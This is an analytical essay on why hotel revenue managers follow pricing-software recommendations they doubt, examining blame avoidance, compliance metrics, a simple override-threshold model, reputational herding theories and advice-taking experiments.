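# Why employees follow pricing software they doubt: blame avoidance and performance metrics

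## What pricing staff do when they review a software price

Revenue management is the practice of setting prices from forecasts of demand and remaining supply. Airlines used it first. Hotels and large landlords adopted it later because they can't recover the income lost when a room sits empty for a night, just as airlines can't for an empty seat. Software now does much of the forecasting. It uses data such as past and current bookings, competitors' prices and public holidays to produce a price for each type of room on each date. Some companies let the software post that price automatically. At others, the price is a recommendation, which an employee may accept or replace with a different price, called an override.

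Companies have employees review the software's prices to catch the ones it gets wrong. Employees may miss a bad price, but they may also accept a price they think is wrong. The second is harder to explain, because they have the authority to change the price. They may fear blame if an override fails, or their employer may score them on how often they follow the software.

### One room on one Saturday

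Take an invented hotel with 100 rooms, 40 of them still unsold for a Saturday three weeks away. The current price is $190. On Tuesday morning the revenue manager opens the pricing screen and finds a recommendation of $230. On the data available to the software this is sensible: a medical conference has booked the convention centre across the road, and the same weekend sold out last year. The evening before, however, a caterer who works at the centre told the manager that the organisers were about to cancel. Nobody has announced anything. She puts the chance of a cancellation at 70%, and thinks that $180 would be the better price. Her estimates for the 40 rooms look like this:

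| Her choice | If the organisers cancel (70%) | If the conference goes ahead (30%) | Average, weighted by those chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $230 | 15 rooms sold, $3,450 | 40 rooms sold, $9,200 | $5,175 |
| Override to $180 | 30 rooms sold, $5,400 | 40 rooms sold, $7,200 | $5,940 |

On her own figures the override is worth $765 more on average. It also carries a 30% chance of costing the hotel $2,000.

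Accepting a recommended price takes almost no effort. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) describes a system used by independent European hotels. The manager sees the current and recommended price for each room and can accept the recommendation with one click, but has to open another screen and type in any other price. The hotel software company Mews describes a similar process in its instructions to users. A banner shows how many recommendations await approval and how much additional revenue they would bring. Users can open an explanation of each price, then accept the prices one at a time or all at once. If they turn on a setting called Autopilot, the system accepts the prices automatically.

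To override the software, the manager in the example types in $180. At many companies she must also write down her reason, which here is something a caterer told her. *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2024), a guide for hotel executives, advises hotels to record every override with its reason and outcome, but does not recommend the same record when staff accept the software's price. A rule that employees must explain a choice is called a justification requirement. When it applies only to overrides, overriding takes more work than accepting and leaves the employee more exposed to blame.

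She could also act on the tip by deleting the conference from the software's list of events and letting it calculate a new price. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management Systems Override Decision-Making*, call this an input override, as opposed to an output override, in which the manager changes the price directly. Some of the revenue managers they interviewed prefer to change inputs because they believe the system can learn from the correction. But when a manager corrects the forecast and then accepts the new price, the records may look as if she simply agreed with the software. From here on, "override" means setting a price other than the recommended one.

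Three weeks later, the manager's supervisor looks at the results. Hotels usually judge a night by its average daily rate (the average price of the rooms sold) and by revenue per available room, which also counts the empty ones. If the manager accepted $230 and the organisers cancelled the conference, the supervisor sees 25 empty rooms at a price set by the system, on a weekend when every hotel in the street had empty rooms. If she overrode the system and the conference went ahead, the supervisor sees a hotel that was full at $180 while its neighbours charged $230. The log shows the manager's name and her remark about the caterer, and the supervisor can easily work out that the override lost $50 on each of 40 rooms.

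If she overrode the software and was right, however, the supervisor sees ten empty rooms and a low price in a poor week. The $1,950 she saved appears nowhere, because nobody observes what the hotel would have earned at $230. There is also no agreed way to estimate it. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet point out in their guide that the hotel industry has no objective measure of whether an override succeeded.

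### What the employee knows, and when the employee is wrong

The caterer's tip is the kind of information that justifies having a person review the price. A trade article, Hospitality Net's *AI Tools in Revenue Management Are Co-Pilots, Not Autopilots*, gives the reverse case, a conference announced only yesterday, which a model trained on historical data cannot take into account. Garcia and colleagues give the example of a hotel whose chef is on leave. For a two-bedroom apartment, the software might recommend $1,900 a month because similar apartments are renting quickly, when the property manager knows that pile-driving starts under its windows in March. The US Department of Justice's complaint against a supplier of rent-setting software, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), also uses local construction as its example of a valid reason for refusing a recommended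 rent.

The information that pricing software lacks is sometimes moral rather than commercial. Booking data can show a sudden rush for seats without showing its cause. In their interview study, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet describe how Air New Zealand's pricing algorithm raised regional fares from around $100 to about $534 after the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch.

An employee who disagrees with the software may still be wrong. People who train revenue managers worry about overconfidence and about algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In one exercise from *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills*, a set of training slides by Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), the system recommends $180 for a night of weak demand, but the manager charges $210, reasoning that the system always misjudges such nights. The slides class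 this reasoning as weak because it rests on perception rather than data. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet also advise hotels, in a separate guide, to override no more than 20% of decisions. Such advice makes sense only if staff override too much at least some of the time, and any account of employees who override too little has to allow for that.

### Deference despite doubt and its neighbours

Deference despite doubt means accepting a recommendation that one believes is probably wrong. The manager does this if she clicks "accept" at $230 while still thinking $180 is the better price. Because the definition depends on what she believes on Tuesday morning, it still applies if the conference goes ahead after all and the hotel earns $2,000 more because she accepted. Deference can therefore benefit the company, but it does harm when employees' doubts are right often enough to be worth acting on.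 If staff suppress their doubts, the company can't easily find out how often they are right.

People also accept recommendations for other reasons, the simplest being justified trust. If the caterer has been wrong twice before and the software has priced this weekend well for several years, the manager may think it over, drop her doubt and decide that $230 is the better bet. Automation researchers use the term "calibrated trust" when a person's reliance on a system matches what the system can do.

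Automation bias is harder to distinguish. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, split it into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking readily available evidence, as the manager would if she left a message about the cancellation unread in her inbox. In the strong form, the person considers the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway because they trust it more than it deserves, as the manager would if she read the message and decided that the software must have allowed for it somehow.

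Strong automation bias and deference despite doubt look nearly identical from the outside, because in both cases the employee has seen the evidence against the software's price and accepts the price anyway. An employee with automation bias gives the software's answer more weight than her own, while one who defers despite doubt still thinks the software is wrong but has some other reason to go along with it. Jovchevski and colleagues draw a similar distinction, holding that deference produced by institutional incentives does not originate in automation bias. Employees will sometimes be half persuaded and fall between the two. A rough test is to ask which price the manager would choose if she owned the hotel and nobody would ever review the decision. If she would choose $180 over the software's price, she is not showing automation bias.

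Managers may also accept the software's prices because they lack time. A hotel with 12 room types that prices 90 days ahead has 1,080 prices to review, and a manager who accepts them in bulk before a meeting has no opinion about most of them. Garcia and colleagues studied family-run hotels of about 50 rooms, where pricing takes up a small part of the manager's week. In their model, considering a price at all takes effort and working out an alternative takes further effort, so copying the recommendation can be sensible when the manager is busy. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. However, a requirement to justify changes can add to the time pressure. A manager who firmly doubts a price but doesn't have ten minutes to write up her reasons is short of time partly because of that rule.

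Finally, the difference may be too small to bother about. If the software recommends $192 and the manager would have chosen $190, she technically thinks the recommendation is wrong, but the term "deference despite doubt" is best kept for gaps that the employee thinks matter.

All of these look the same in the hotel's records. The entry shows the date, the room type, a recommended price of $230, a final price of $230 and the word "accepted". It has no field for what the manager believed. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that staff adopt, so it also depends on what counts as adopting. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage counted any price within 1% of the recommendation. An acceptance rate of 90% could come from excellent software and contented staff, a team that accepts recommendations in bulk, or people who are afraid of their regional director. A low rate does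 not rule out deference either, because staff might override freely on quiet Tuesdays but accept the recommendations on weekends, when a mistake would be noticed.

Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the log to distinguish between employees' reasons for following the software. They can ask employees for their own price before showing them the software's, or change what employees stand to lose while keeping their information the same and see whether their decisions change.

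### What the employee answers for

What an employee stands to lose depends on how the company judges their work. An outcome measure scores employees on results such as revenue, profit or occupancy. In the invented hotel, overriding the software scores better on average under such a measure. But a single Saturday is a poor guide to anyone's skill, because a manager who makes the better choice will still look worse for it three times in ten.

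A compliance measure scores employees on how often they follow the software. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet interviewed a revenue management consultant who described a performance indicator that limits the number of overrides, "which I don't like but must comply with". In their training slides, they note that some hotels have indicators for overrides and many do not, and they quote a manager who follows the recommended rate because doing so is one of the hotel's performance indicators. They classify this remark as status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. That seems wrong, because the manager is giving a reason, and a good one for somebody whose appraisal depends on the indicator. The remark illustrates a compliance measure at work, but it doesn't show whether the manager doubted the rates.

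Companies have good reasons for such measures. The 20% ceiling on overrides in the Mohammed and Denizci Guillet guide is meant to protect the system's accuracy and its ability to learn, which constant manual changes can disrupt. But a ceiling treats an override based on a caterer's tip the same as one based on a hunch.

A supervisor could also judge the manager's reasoning by asking what the manager knew on Tuesday, how reliable that information was, and whether it supported a price of $180. Researchers distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) is about this distinction. A compliance measure can be mistaken for process accountability because it also ignores the result, but it checks only whether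 the employee followed the software. A manager who thought hard and overrode the software therefore scores worse than one who accepted its price without reviewing it.

Blame can affect the decision whichever performance measure the company uses. Blame avoidance means choosing the option that is easiest to defend if things go wrong, even when another looks better. In political science, Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore shift responsibility, look for scapegoats, and give up discretion even where using it could have won them credit. The hotel manager who accepts $230 also gives up discretion, and she can blame the software if the weekend goes badly. The analogy is limited because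 a supervisor, unlike an electorate, may have worked with the manager for years and can ask her what happened. It would take evidence from workplaces to show whether supervisors punish a failed override more than a failed acceptance, and whether employees expect them to.

Two testable claims about deference despite doubt follow. The first is that, given the same information, staff will accept more prices they think are wrong if the company scores them on following the software than if it scores them on results. The second is that staff will accept more such prices when they can blame a bad result on the software than when they will be held responsible either way. A compliance measure penalises a manager as soon as she overrides a price, whatever the result, whereas blame matters only if something goes wrong. The two effects are hard to separate in a real hotel, because a manager who has used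 up her 20% override allowance and then wrongly overrides another price has both lost the company money and broken its policy.

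## How blame and performance measures change the decision to override

A simple model with four quantities can separate the effects of blame and of a compliance measure, which are harder to separate in a real hotel. The employee's doubt, q, is the probability she assigns to the recommendation being wrong. A is the blame she expects if she accepts a wrong price, and O is the blame she expects if she overrides a right one. The last quantity, c, is the penalty she bears for any override, whatever the outcome, such as ten minutes spent writing up a reason or a point off her compliance score.

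If she accepts the price, she can expect blame of q × A on average. If she overrides it, she can expect (1 − q) × O, and she pays c for certain. Overriding is therefore better for her only when q × A is greater than (1 − q) × O + c, which rearranges to

q > (O + c) / (A + O)

The fraction on the right is her override threshold, the amount of doubt she needs before changing the price is in her interest. The model is an illustration with invented figures. It assumes that every price is either right or wrong, that an override corrects a wrong price and makes a right one wrong, that she gets no credit for a successful override, and that she wants only to limit the harm to herself. Her doubt is what remains after she takes the recommendation itself into account.

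| Blame for accepting a wrong price (A) | Blame for overriding a right price (O) | Cost of any override (c) | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.00 |

If the manager is blamed equally for both errors and overriding requires no paperwork, she overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. This is close to what the owner would want at the hotel with the doubtful conference. Accepting $230 loses $1,950 if the organisers cancel, and overriding loses $2,000 if they don't, so the threshold based on money alone is 2,000 / 3,950, or 0.51. The manager's doubt was 0.70, which is high enough to override. But if her supervisor tends to blame the software for a bad price she accepted, A falls to 2, the threshold rises to 0.83, and she accepts the software's price despite her doubt.

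The penalty for overriding matters more in such a hotel than in one that assigns blame evenly. When A and O are both 10, a penalty of 2 raises the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.60. When A is 2, the same penalty raises it from 0.83 to 1.00, so even being certain that the software is wrong isn't enough to make overriding the better choice for the employee. A small penalty can have this effect because it only has to match the blame for going along with the software, which may be very little.

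Blame and compliance scores also affect a confident employee differently. Her fear of being blamed for a failed override fades as her confidence grows, because she no longer expects the override to fail. As long as accepting a wrong price carries some blame and overriding carries no penalty in itself, she will override once she is sure enough. A compliance measure takes the same point off her score whether she is guessing or has the cancellation notice in her hand. An employee who accepts a price she knows is wrong is therefore more likely to be responding to the compliance measure than to fear of blame for a failed override.

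### A thousand prices

Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 prices, of which 100 are wrong. She strongly doubts 50 of the prices (q = 0.9), and 45 of those are wrong. She has weaker doubts about another 50 (q = 0.7), of which 35 are wrong. The remaining 900 look fine to her, but 20 of them are wrong.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.83 | Threshold 0.92 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices overridden | 100 | 50 | 0 |
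| Wrong prices caught | 80 | 45 | 0 |
| Right prices changed by mistake | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong prices the hotel ends up charging | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 95% | 100% |

She knows the same things in all three columns. Only her incentives differ, and by the last column the hotel is paying for a review that changes nothing. Head office couldn't tell this from the acceptance rate, and an audit of her overrides would also mislead it. Her overrides are correct 80% of the time at the lowest threshold and 90% of the time at 0.83, so she would seem to be judging prices better even though she lets 35 more wrong prices through.

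All this depends on her doubts being accurate. If only 40 of the 100 prices she doubted were wrong, overriding all of them would fix 40 prices and spoil 60 that were right, and the hotel would do better with a manager too nervous to override any. Companies that complain of too many overrides believe they employ people whose doubts are mostly wrong, and for them a high threshold for overriding is a benefit.

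An outcome measure lowers the threshold. Suppose the hotel pays a bonus on revenue, and each error of either kind costs her 10 in lost bonus. A rises from 2 to 12 and O from 10 to 20. With c still at 2, the threshold drops from 1.00 to 22/32, or 0.69, and she again overrides all 100 prices she doubts. For this to work, the bonus must respond to individual prices enough for her to notice, and an annual bonus for the whole hotel probably doesn't. Credit for successful overrides would also lower the threshold. If each one earned her 6, the threshold without the bonus would be 12/18, or 0.67. That credit would be hard to award, though, because hotels can't easily tell which overrides succeeded.

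### Recommendations that change the cost of an error

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop a fuller model centred on the same threshold. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and an algorithm recommends release or jail. The judge can err by jailing someone who would not have committed a crime or by releasing someone who then commits one. Either error causes a loss to society. The model adds a private loss for the judge, which applies only when the error also goes against the recommendation.

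If both errors carry a loss of 1, a judge with no private loss at stake releases anyone whose chance of causing trouble is 50% or less. If the judge also bears a private loss of 2 when a release goes badly after the algorithm recommended jail, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% then jails the defendant despite thinking that release is the better decision. In the notation of the pricing example, A is 1, O is 3, and the judge needs to be 75% sure that the algorithm is wrong.

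This model is more realistic than one that takes the employee's doubt as given, because its recommendations also carry information. A recommendation can usefully change what the judge believes, but it can also have the unhelpful effect of changing what the judge has to lose. So if hotel staff start charging prices closer to the software's after a company installs it, that alone doesn't show they are acting out of fear, because they may have learned from the recommendations.

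In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a judge and an algorithm each have a clue the other lacks, a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge and the algorithm are each wrong 25% of the time on their own. A judge who treats the recommendation purely as information is wrong only 12.5% of the time. A judge so afraid of erring against the recommendation that she always follows it is wrong 25% of the time, because she ignores her own clue. They also prove that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. This can happen when the human knows much more than the algorithm but the personal penalty for erring against the recommendation is high enough that she follows it anyway. A hotel manager with good local contacts and crude software would be in that position.

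McLaughlin and Spiess attribute the personal penalty for overriding an algorithm mainly to institutions. A doctor whose patient comes to harm must show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is easier if the doctor did what the algorithm recommended. A manager who hires someone against the advice of a screening test will find it harder to explain a bad hire. People who review a judge's reasoning are supposed to ignore the outcome, but knowing it may affect their judgment. The penalties are also likely to be lopsided, because nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved well or that a rejected applicant would have been excellent.

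Loss aversion could also make people reluctant to override. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that their model follows from this if people use the recommendation as their reference point for losses. Someone who feels such losses twice as strongly as gains would need to be 67% sure, instead of 50%, before overriding. That person would defer even if no supervisor checked, so blame is not the only possible explanation for deference. An owner who prices her own hotel has no boss to blame her, so if she too accepts prices that she thinks are probably wrong, loss aversion is a better explanation than fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions as related evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks, but their own contribution is theoretical.

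McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty c for every deviation, whether or not it leads to an error, which gives exactly the threshold (O + c) / (A + O). Under this version, people may follow advice they are certain is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess think this is less realistic for judges and doctors, but say it fits cases where the system's designer penalizes deviation. A compliance measure imposes this kind of penalty on employees who override the software.

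In this framework, when an employee's goals differ from the company's, pressure to follow the recommendation can bring her decisions closer to what the company wants. A hotel manager who finds empty rooms embarrassing might cut prices too readily, and the same pressure that stops her acting on a good tip would also stop her cutting prices too far. Where the goals match, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation. The employee then has nothing to deviate from and can use what she knows. They prove that, if she faces no private penalty when there is no recommendation, some policy of this kind does at least as well as either the human or the algorithm alone.

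### When the company can measure only agreement

The manager has to do some work to form her doubts about the software's prices. She talks to the caterer, checks whether the roadworks have started, or asks why a Thursday in February is suddenly selling. This work is hard to measure, especially when she ends up deciding that the software was right.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine work an employer can measure with work it can't. They argued that incentive pay affects which tasks people attend to as well as how hard they work. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to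 her pupils.

They prove a strong version of this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are spent. If the homeowner offers any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder will spend every hour on that. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind taking financial risks.

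The builder's bonus only takes time away from careful work. A compliance measure has a similar effect on price checking, and arguably a worse one, because it also penalises the manager for acting on what she finds. Once her threshold reaches 1.00, she has no reason to ring the convention centre, because she would accept the price whatever she heard.

The effect on the log could be the same as that of blame. Suppose the manager has a threshold of 0.50, so she acts on all her doubts, but she checks half as thoroughly and so doubts 50 prices instead of 100, with the same mix of strong and weak doubts. She then catches 40 wrong prices and has an acceptance rate of 95%. The manager who checked everything but feared blame had the same acceptance rate but caught 45. A company that wanted to help would need to know which manager it had, because reassurance about blame would do little for the one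 who checks less thoroughly.

If this is right, employees who follow the software despite their doubts may eventually stop doubting it, because they have little reason to form doubts they can't act on. After a year or two, they may honestly report no objection to its prices. Interviews with long-serving staff would then understate how much the performance measure had changed their behaviour. This goes beyond what Holmstrom and Milgrom proved, but it follows naturally from their account of attention.

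Their result may not hold when one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task can then help the unmeasured one. A manager who stops adjusting routine Tuesday prices has more time to check the price for an unusual Saturday, so a loose ceiling on overrides, such as the 20% that Mohammed and Denizci Guillet recommend, might improve her checking. A target close to full acceptance would leave her little room to override even the Saturday price.

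Switching to an outcome measure such as revenue does not solve the problem alone, because revenue is also only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. They argue that a franchisee owns the business and will look after its long-term value, whereas a salaried manager with a large bonus might neglect it. A revenue manager could likewise earn a large bonus by charging prices that guests resent, like those Air New Zealand's algorithm produced after the Christchurch shooting.

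### Agreeing to look competent, overriding to look skilled

In the pricing example, blame is a number the supervisor assigns. Some economists instead derive it from what an employer infers about a person's ability. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore their own valuable information. This copying is bad for society but can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations.

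In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is what the model calls smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers receive useful information about the investment and dumb ones receive noise. The labour market judges both by what they chose and how it turned out. Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they all see parts of the same truth. If the two managers disagree, at least one of them is probably dumb, so the second may copy the first to avoid that suspicion. If the investment then fails, the market can attribute the failure to bad luck of the kind that misleads smart managers together. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the motive as sharing the blame.

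Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment titled *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers will usually herd even if smart people's errors are unrelated. Suppose an investment has a 55% chance of success. The first manager hears good news and invests. The second hears bad news of equal strength, which cancels out the good news and brings the chance back to 55%. Investing is still more likely to prove the second manager right, so a manager who cares only about seeming able will invest, even if a failure would cost the firm much more than a success would earn.

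Supervisors who count right and wrong calls can discourage worthwhile overrides. Suppose the hotel manager thought a cancellation was only 40% likely, but expected it to cost the hotel $6,000 if she left the price alone, while a needless override would cost $2,000. Overriding would be worth $1,200 on average (40% of $6,000 less 60% of $2,000). But the override would probably prove needless and be counted as a wrong call, which would teach her to accept the software's price.

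The software can stand in for the first manager, but imperfectly, because it has no career to protect and a supervisor may have firmer views about its quality than about a colleague's. The assumption that smart people see the same truth fits routine prices, where a competent manager and the software use the same booking data. Disagreement there suggests a mistake, and the supervisor will probably suspect the person. The assumption fits the caterer's tip badly because the software had no access to that information. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they have more confidence in their own information and a bad result does them less damage. A newly hired revenue manager should then defer to the software more than a respected one with the same tip.

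Concern for reputation can also lead employees to override the software. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who know how skilled they are. Highly skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm, and the rest forecast worse. The company wants the highly skilled workers to use their own judgement and the rest to follow the algorithm. But if workers did this, any override would prove that a worker was highly skilled, so the less skilled would want to override too. In the model, less skilled workers therefore override some of the time, even though they know the algorithm forecasts better than they do, because a worker who never overrides looks dispensable.

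The damage can be large enough that human review makes forecasts less accurate than the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's numerical example, the less skilled worker is right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the skilled worker 62%, and the two types of worker are equally common. If each did what the company wanted, forecasts would be right 61% of the time. Instead, the less skilled worker follows the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements, and overall accuracy falls to 58.5%. Less accurate algorithms make the problem worse, because overriding them is less risky and skilled workers disagree with them more often.

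In the pricing model, a reputation for skill works like a negative c, a small reward for every override. With A and O both at 10 and a reward of 4, the threshold is 6/20, or 0.30. The manager then changes some prices that she thinks are probably right, as companies that complain of too many overrides would expect.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers avoid AI advice to look good. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would rate them, and the best 30% would be invited back at double pay. In one group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy. In another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer, and workers knew this. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases and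 were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for those whose switching was private.

The workers held back from using the AI's advice even though they knew the specialist had been told to rate them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their strong records made no difference. Their fear was reasonable. When Almog had returning workers rate one another, with pay that depended on picking an accurate partner, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people used less AI advice when others could see them using it, even when only their image was at stake.

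This is good evidence against assuming that employees always find it safest to agree with a machine. But the setting had nothing like a compliance measure, nobody had to justify ignoring the AI, and each answer was plainly right or wrong. When a company scores employees on how often they accept the software's recommendations, they know how it regards an override and don't have to guess whether independence will impress anyone.

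Without such a score, how a supervisor judges an override depends largely on what she thinks good employees know. If she believes that the best revenue managers have information the software lacks, an override may look like skill, as in Weitzner's model. It looks like a mistake if she believes that good managers and good software should reach the same price from the same data, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model. She must also be able to see the recommendation to know that anyone departed from it. Weitzner adds that the decisions should be important and fairly rare, because an employer who sees many results soon learns who is skilled and doesn't need to infer it from overrides. Hotels set prices often, but they get so little feedback on each override that they may learn about a manager's skill much more slowly than the number of prices suggests.

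The same manager could respond to both pressures, overriding the software on quiet weekdays to look skilled and accepting its weekend prices to avoid blame. To test this, a researcher would have to compare how often she overrides prices she doubts on cheap and expensive nights.

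## Experiments on deferring when an adviser can take the blame

In the pricing model, an employee's override threshold depends heavily on A, the blame she expects for accepting a wrong price. Researchers would struggle to vary A inside a company, because head office would have to excuse half its revenue managers for accepting wrong prices and not the other half. They can vary it easily in an experiment by giving everyone the same doubtful recommendation and promising some participants that they won't have to answer for following it. They then check whether those participants follow it more closely than the others.

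Five experiments bear on the question, some more directly than others. None used pricing staff or scored people on how often they agreed with the adviser, so they test the claim about blame but not the claim about compliance measures. Their results conflict. In the most relevant one, managers used a human adviser, but not an AI, to protect themselves from blame.

### A poor forecast and a ready excuse

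Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, recruited working managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who each had a budget and supervised at least one person. The managers played the head of a business unit that makes walking frames and had to decide how many to produce in the coming year. They all received the same sales forecast from an adviser and could adjust it. Some managers read that the adviser was a marketing expert and others that it was an AI specialising in forecasts.

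The adviser's forecasts were also deliberately bad. Sales in the exercise grew by about 5% a year with random swings, but the researchers calculated each forecast as 70% of last year's sales plus 30% of last year's forecast, a method that lags behind a rising trend. For example, if the unit had sold 250,000 frames against a forecast of 240,000, the method would give 247,000 for the next year, while 5% growth would give 262,500. The managers saw five years of these forecasts beside the actual sales before they decided, so they had a fair chance to notice how inaccurate they were.

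A manager whose final forecast missed by more than 10% could expect the board to question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters, or about two sentences. In two of the four groups, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged were exempt from justifying a miss, however large.

In the pricing model, the exemption sets A to zero and leaves O, the blame for a failed override, unchanged. A manager who cared only about avoiding the justification would then have a threshold of 1.00 and never change the forecast. But the managers also had a financial reason to correct it, because they earned a tiny share of the unit's profit, which fell with every frame they over- or underproduced.

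| Adviser | Exemption for leaving the forecast alone | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Marketing expert | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

With the human adviser, managers adjusted the bad forecast by little more than half as much when they had the exemption as when they didn't, and their final forecasts were somewhat worse. This is the result to expect if managers defer to avoid blame. With the AI, they adjusted the forecast slightly more when they had the exemption, and their accuracy stayed the same.

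The managers saw the adviser's forecast without first being asked for their own, so their doubts have to be inferred. Managers who made larger adjustments expected their final forecast to be more accurate, which suggests that those who adjusted less knew they were settling for a worse number. But the managers rated the adviser's competence 4.5 out of 7 on average, so many of them may have doubted the forecast only mildly.

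The evidence is stronger for some of these contrasts than for others. In Aschauer and colleagues' main regression, the effect of the exemption with a human adviser has a p-value of 0.008. If the exemption made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The contrast between the human and the AI has a p-value of 0.059, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The evidence that accuracy fell in the human group is weaker still, with a p-value of 0.090 on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Adviser, exemption and the control variables together explain only about 5% of the variation in adjustments.

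The groups were small and may not have been fully comparable. The researchers collected data from 225 managers but dropped everyone who failed a comprehension question. That left 143 managers, 87 in the groups without the exemption and 56 in the groups with it. If the groups began at similar sizes, the exempted groups lost more people, and the careful readers who remained in them may differ from the other managers in ways unrelated to blame.

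The stakes were also low. A perfect forecast would have earned a manager 67 cents on top of a fixed fee of €1.25, and each percentage point of error reduced that bonus by three or four cents. The exempted managers with a human adviser therefore gave up about five cents through less accurate forecasts for a better chance of avoiding a two-sentence written justification. Aschauer and colleagues acknowledge that having to write a short justification is much less serious than losing a reputation. Because both the bonus and the penalty were small, it is hard to guess how the same people would weigh a real bonus against a real reprimand.

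### Why the managers did not use the AI as an excuse

The managers with a human adviser may only have been avoiding a chore. Aschauer and colleagues argue that the chore is equally tedious with either adviser, so managers with an AI should have avoided it too. This is reasonable, but it relies on the difference between the two groups, which has a p-value of 0.059. If that difference is due to chance, laziness could still explain the drop in the human group.

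Exempted managers rated themselves less responsible for the final forecast than the others did, whether the adviser was the AI (p = 0.010) or the marketing expert (p = 0.001). So the AI did relieve them of some sense of responsibility, but they still corrected its forecast.

Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept blame placed on a human expert more readily than blame placed on an algorithm. This may well be true in offices, but it doesn't fit the experiment well. The rule excused everyone who left the forecast unchanged, whether it came from the expert or the AI, and there was no superior to persuade. The explanation works only if the managers acted on expectations from their own jobs that the instructions had made irrelevant. General distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the result, because without the exemption the managers adjusted the AI's forecast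 about as much as the expert's, and they rated the two equally competent.

Managers who saw the AI as socially competent were an exception. Among exempted managers with an AI adviser, those who rated its social competence low adjusted by 6.85% on average, while those who rated it high adjusted by 4.48% and made larger errors (18.94% against 15.85%). Aschauer and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can serve as a scapegoat if it seems human enough to be held accountable.

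That conclusion needs caution because the averages imply that only about 12 managers rated the AI highly. Their adjustments were still closer to the 5.18% made by managers without any exemption than to the 2.76% made by those who could blame a human. The p-value for the exception is 0.071. The rating also came from a questionnaire about attitudes to robots, which measures how comfortable people feel dealing with a machine more than how well the machine handles people. Managers who are comfortable with AI may simply be more willing to leave its forecasts alone.

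A revenue manager rarely gets to choose whether a person or software recommends a price. Her adviser is the software, and what varies is whether her supervisor will excuse her for following it. For pricing staff, the comparison between the two AI groups is therefore more relevant than the one between human and AI advisers, and the excuse did not increase deference to the AI. This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that software protects employees from blame, although it comes from 77 managers making one forecast each.

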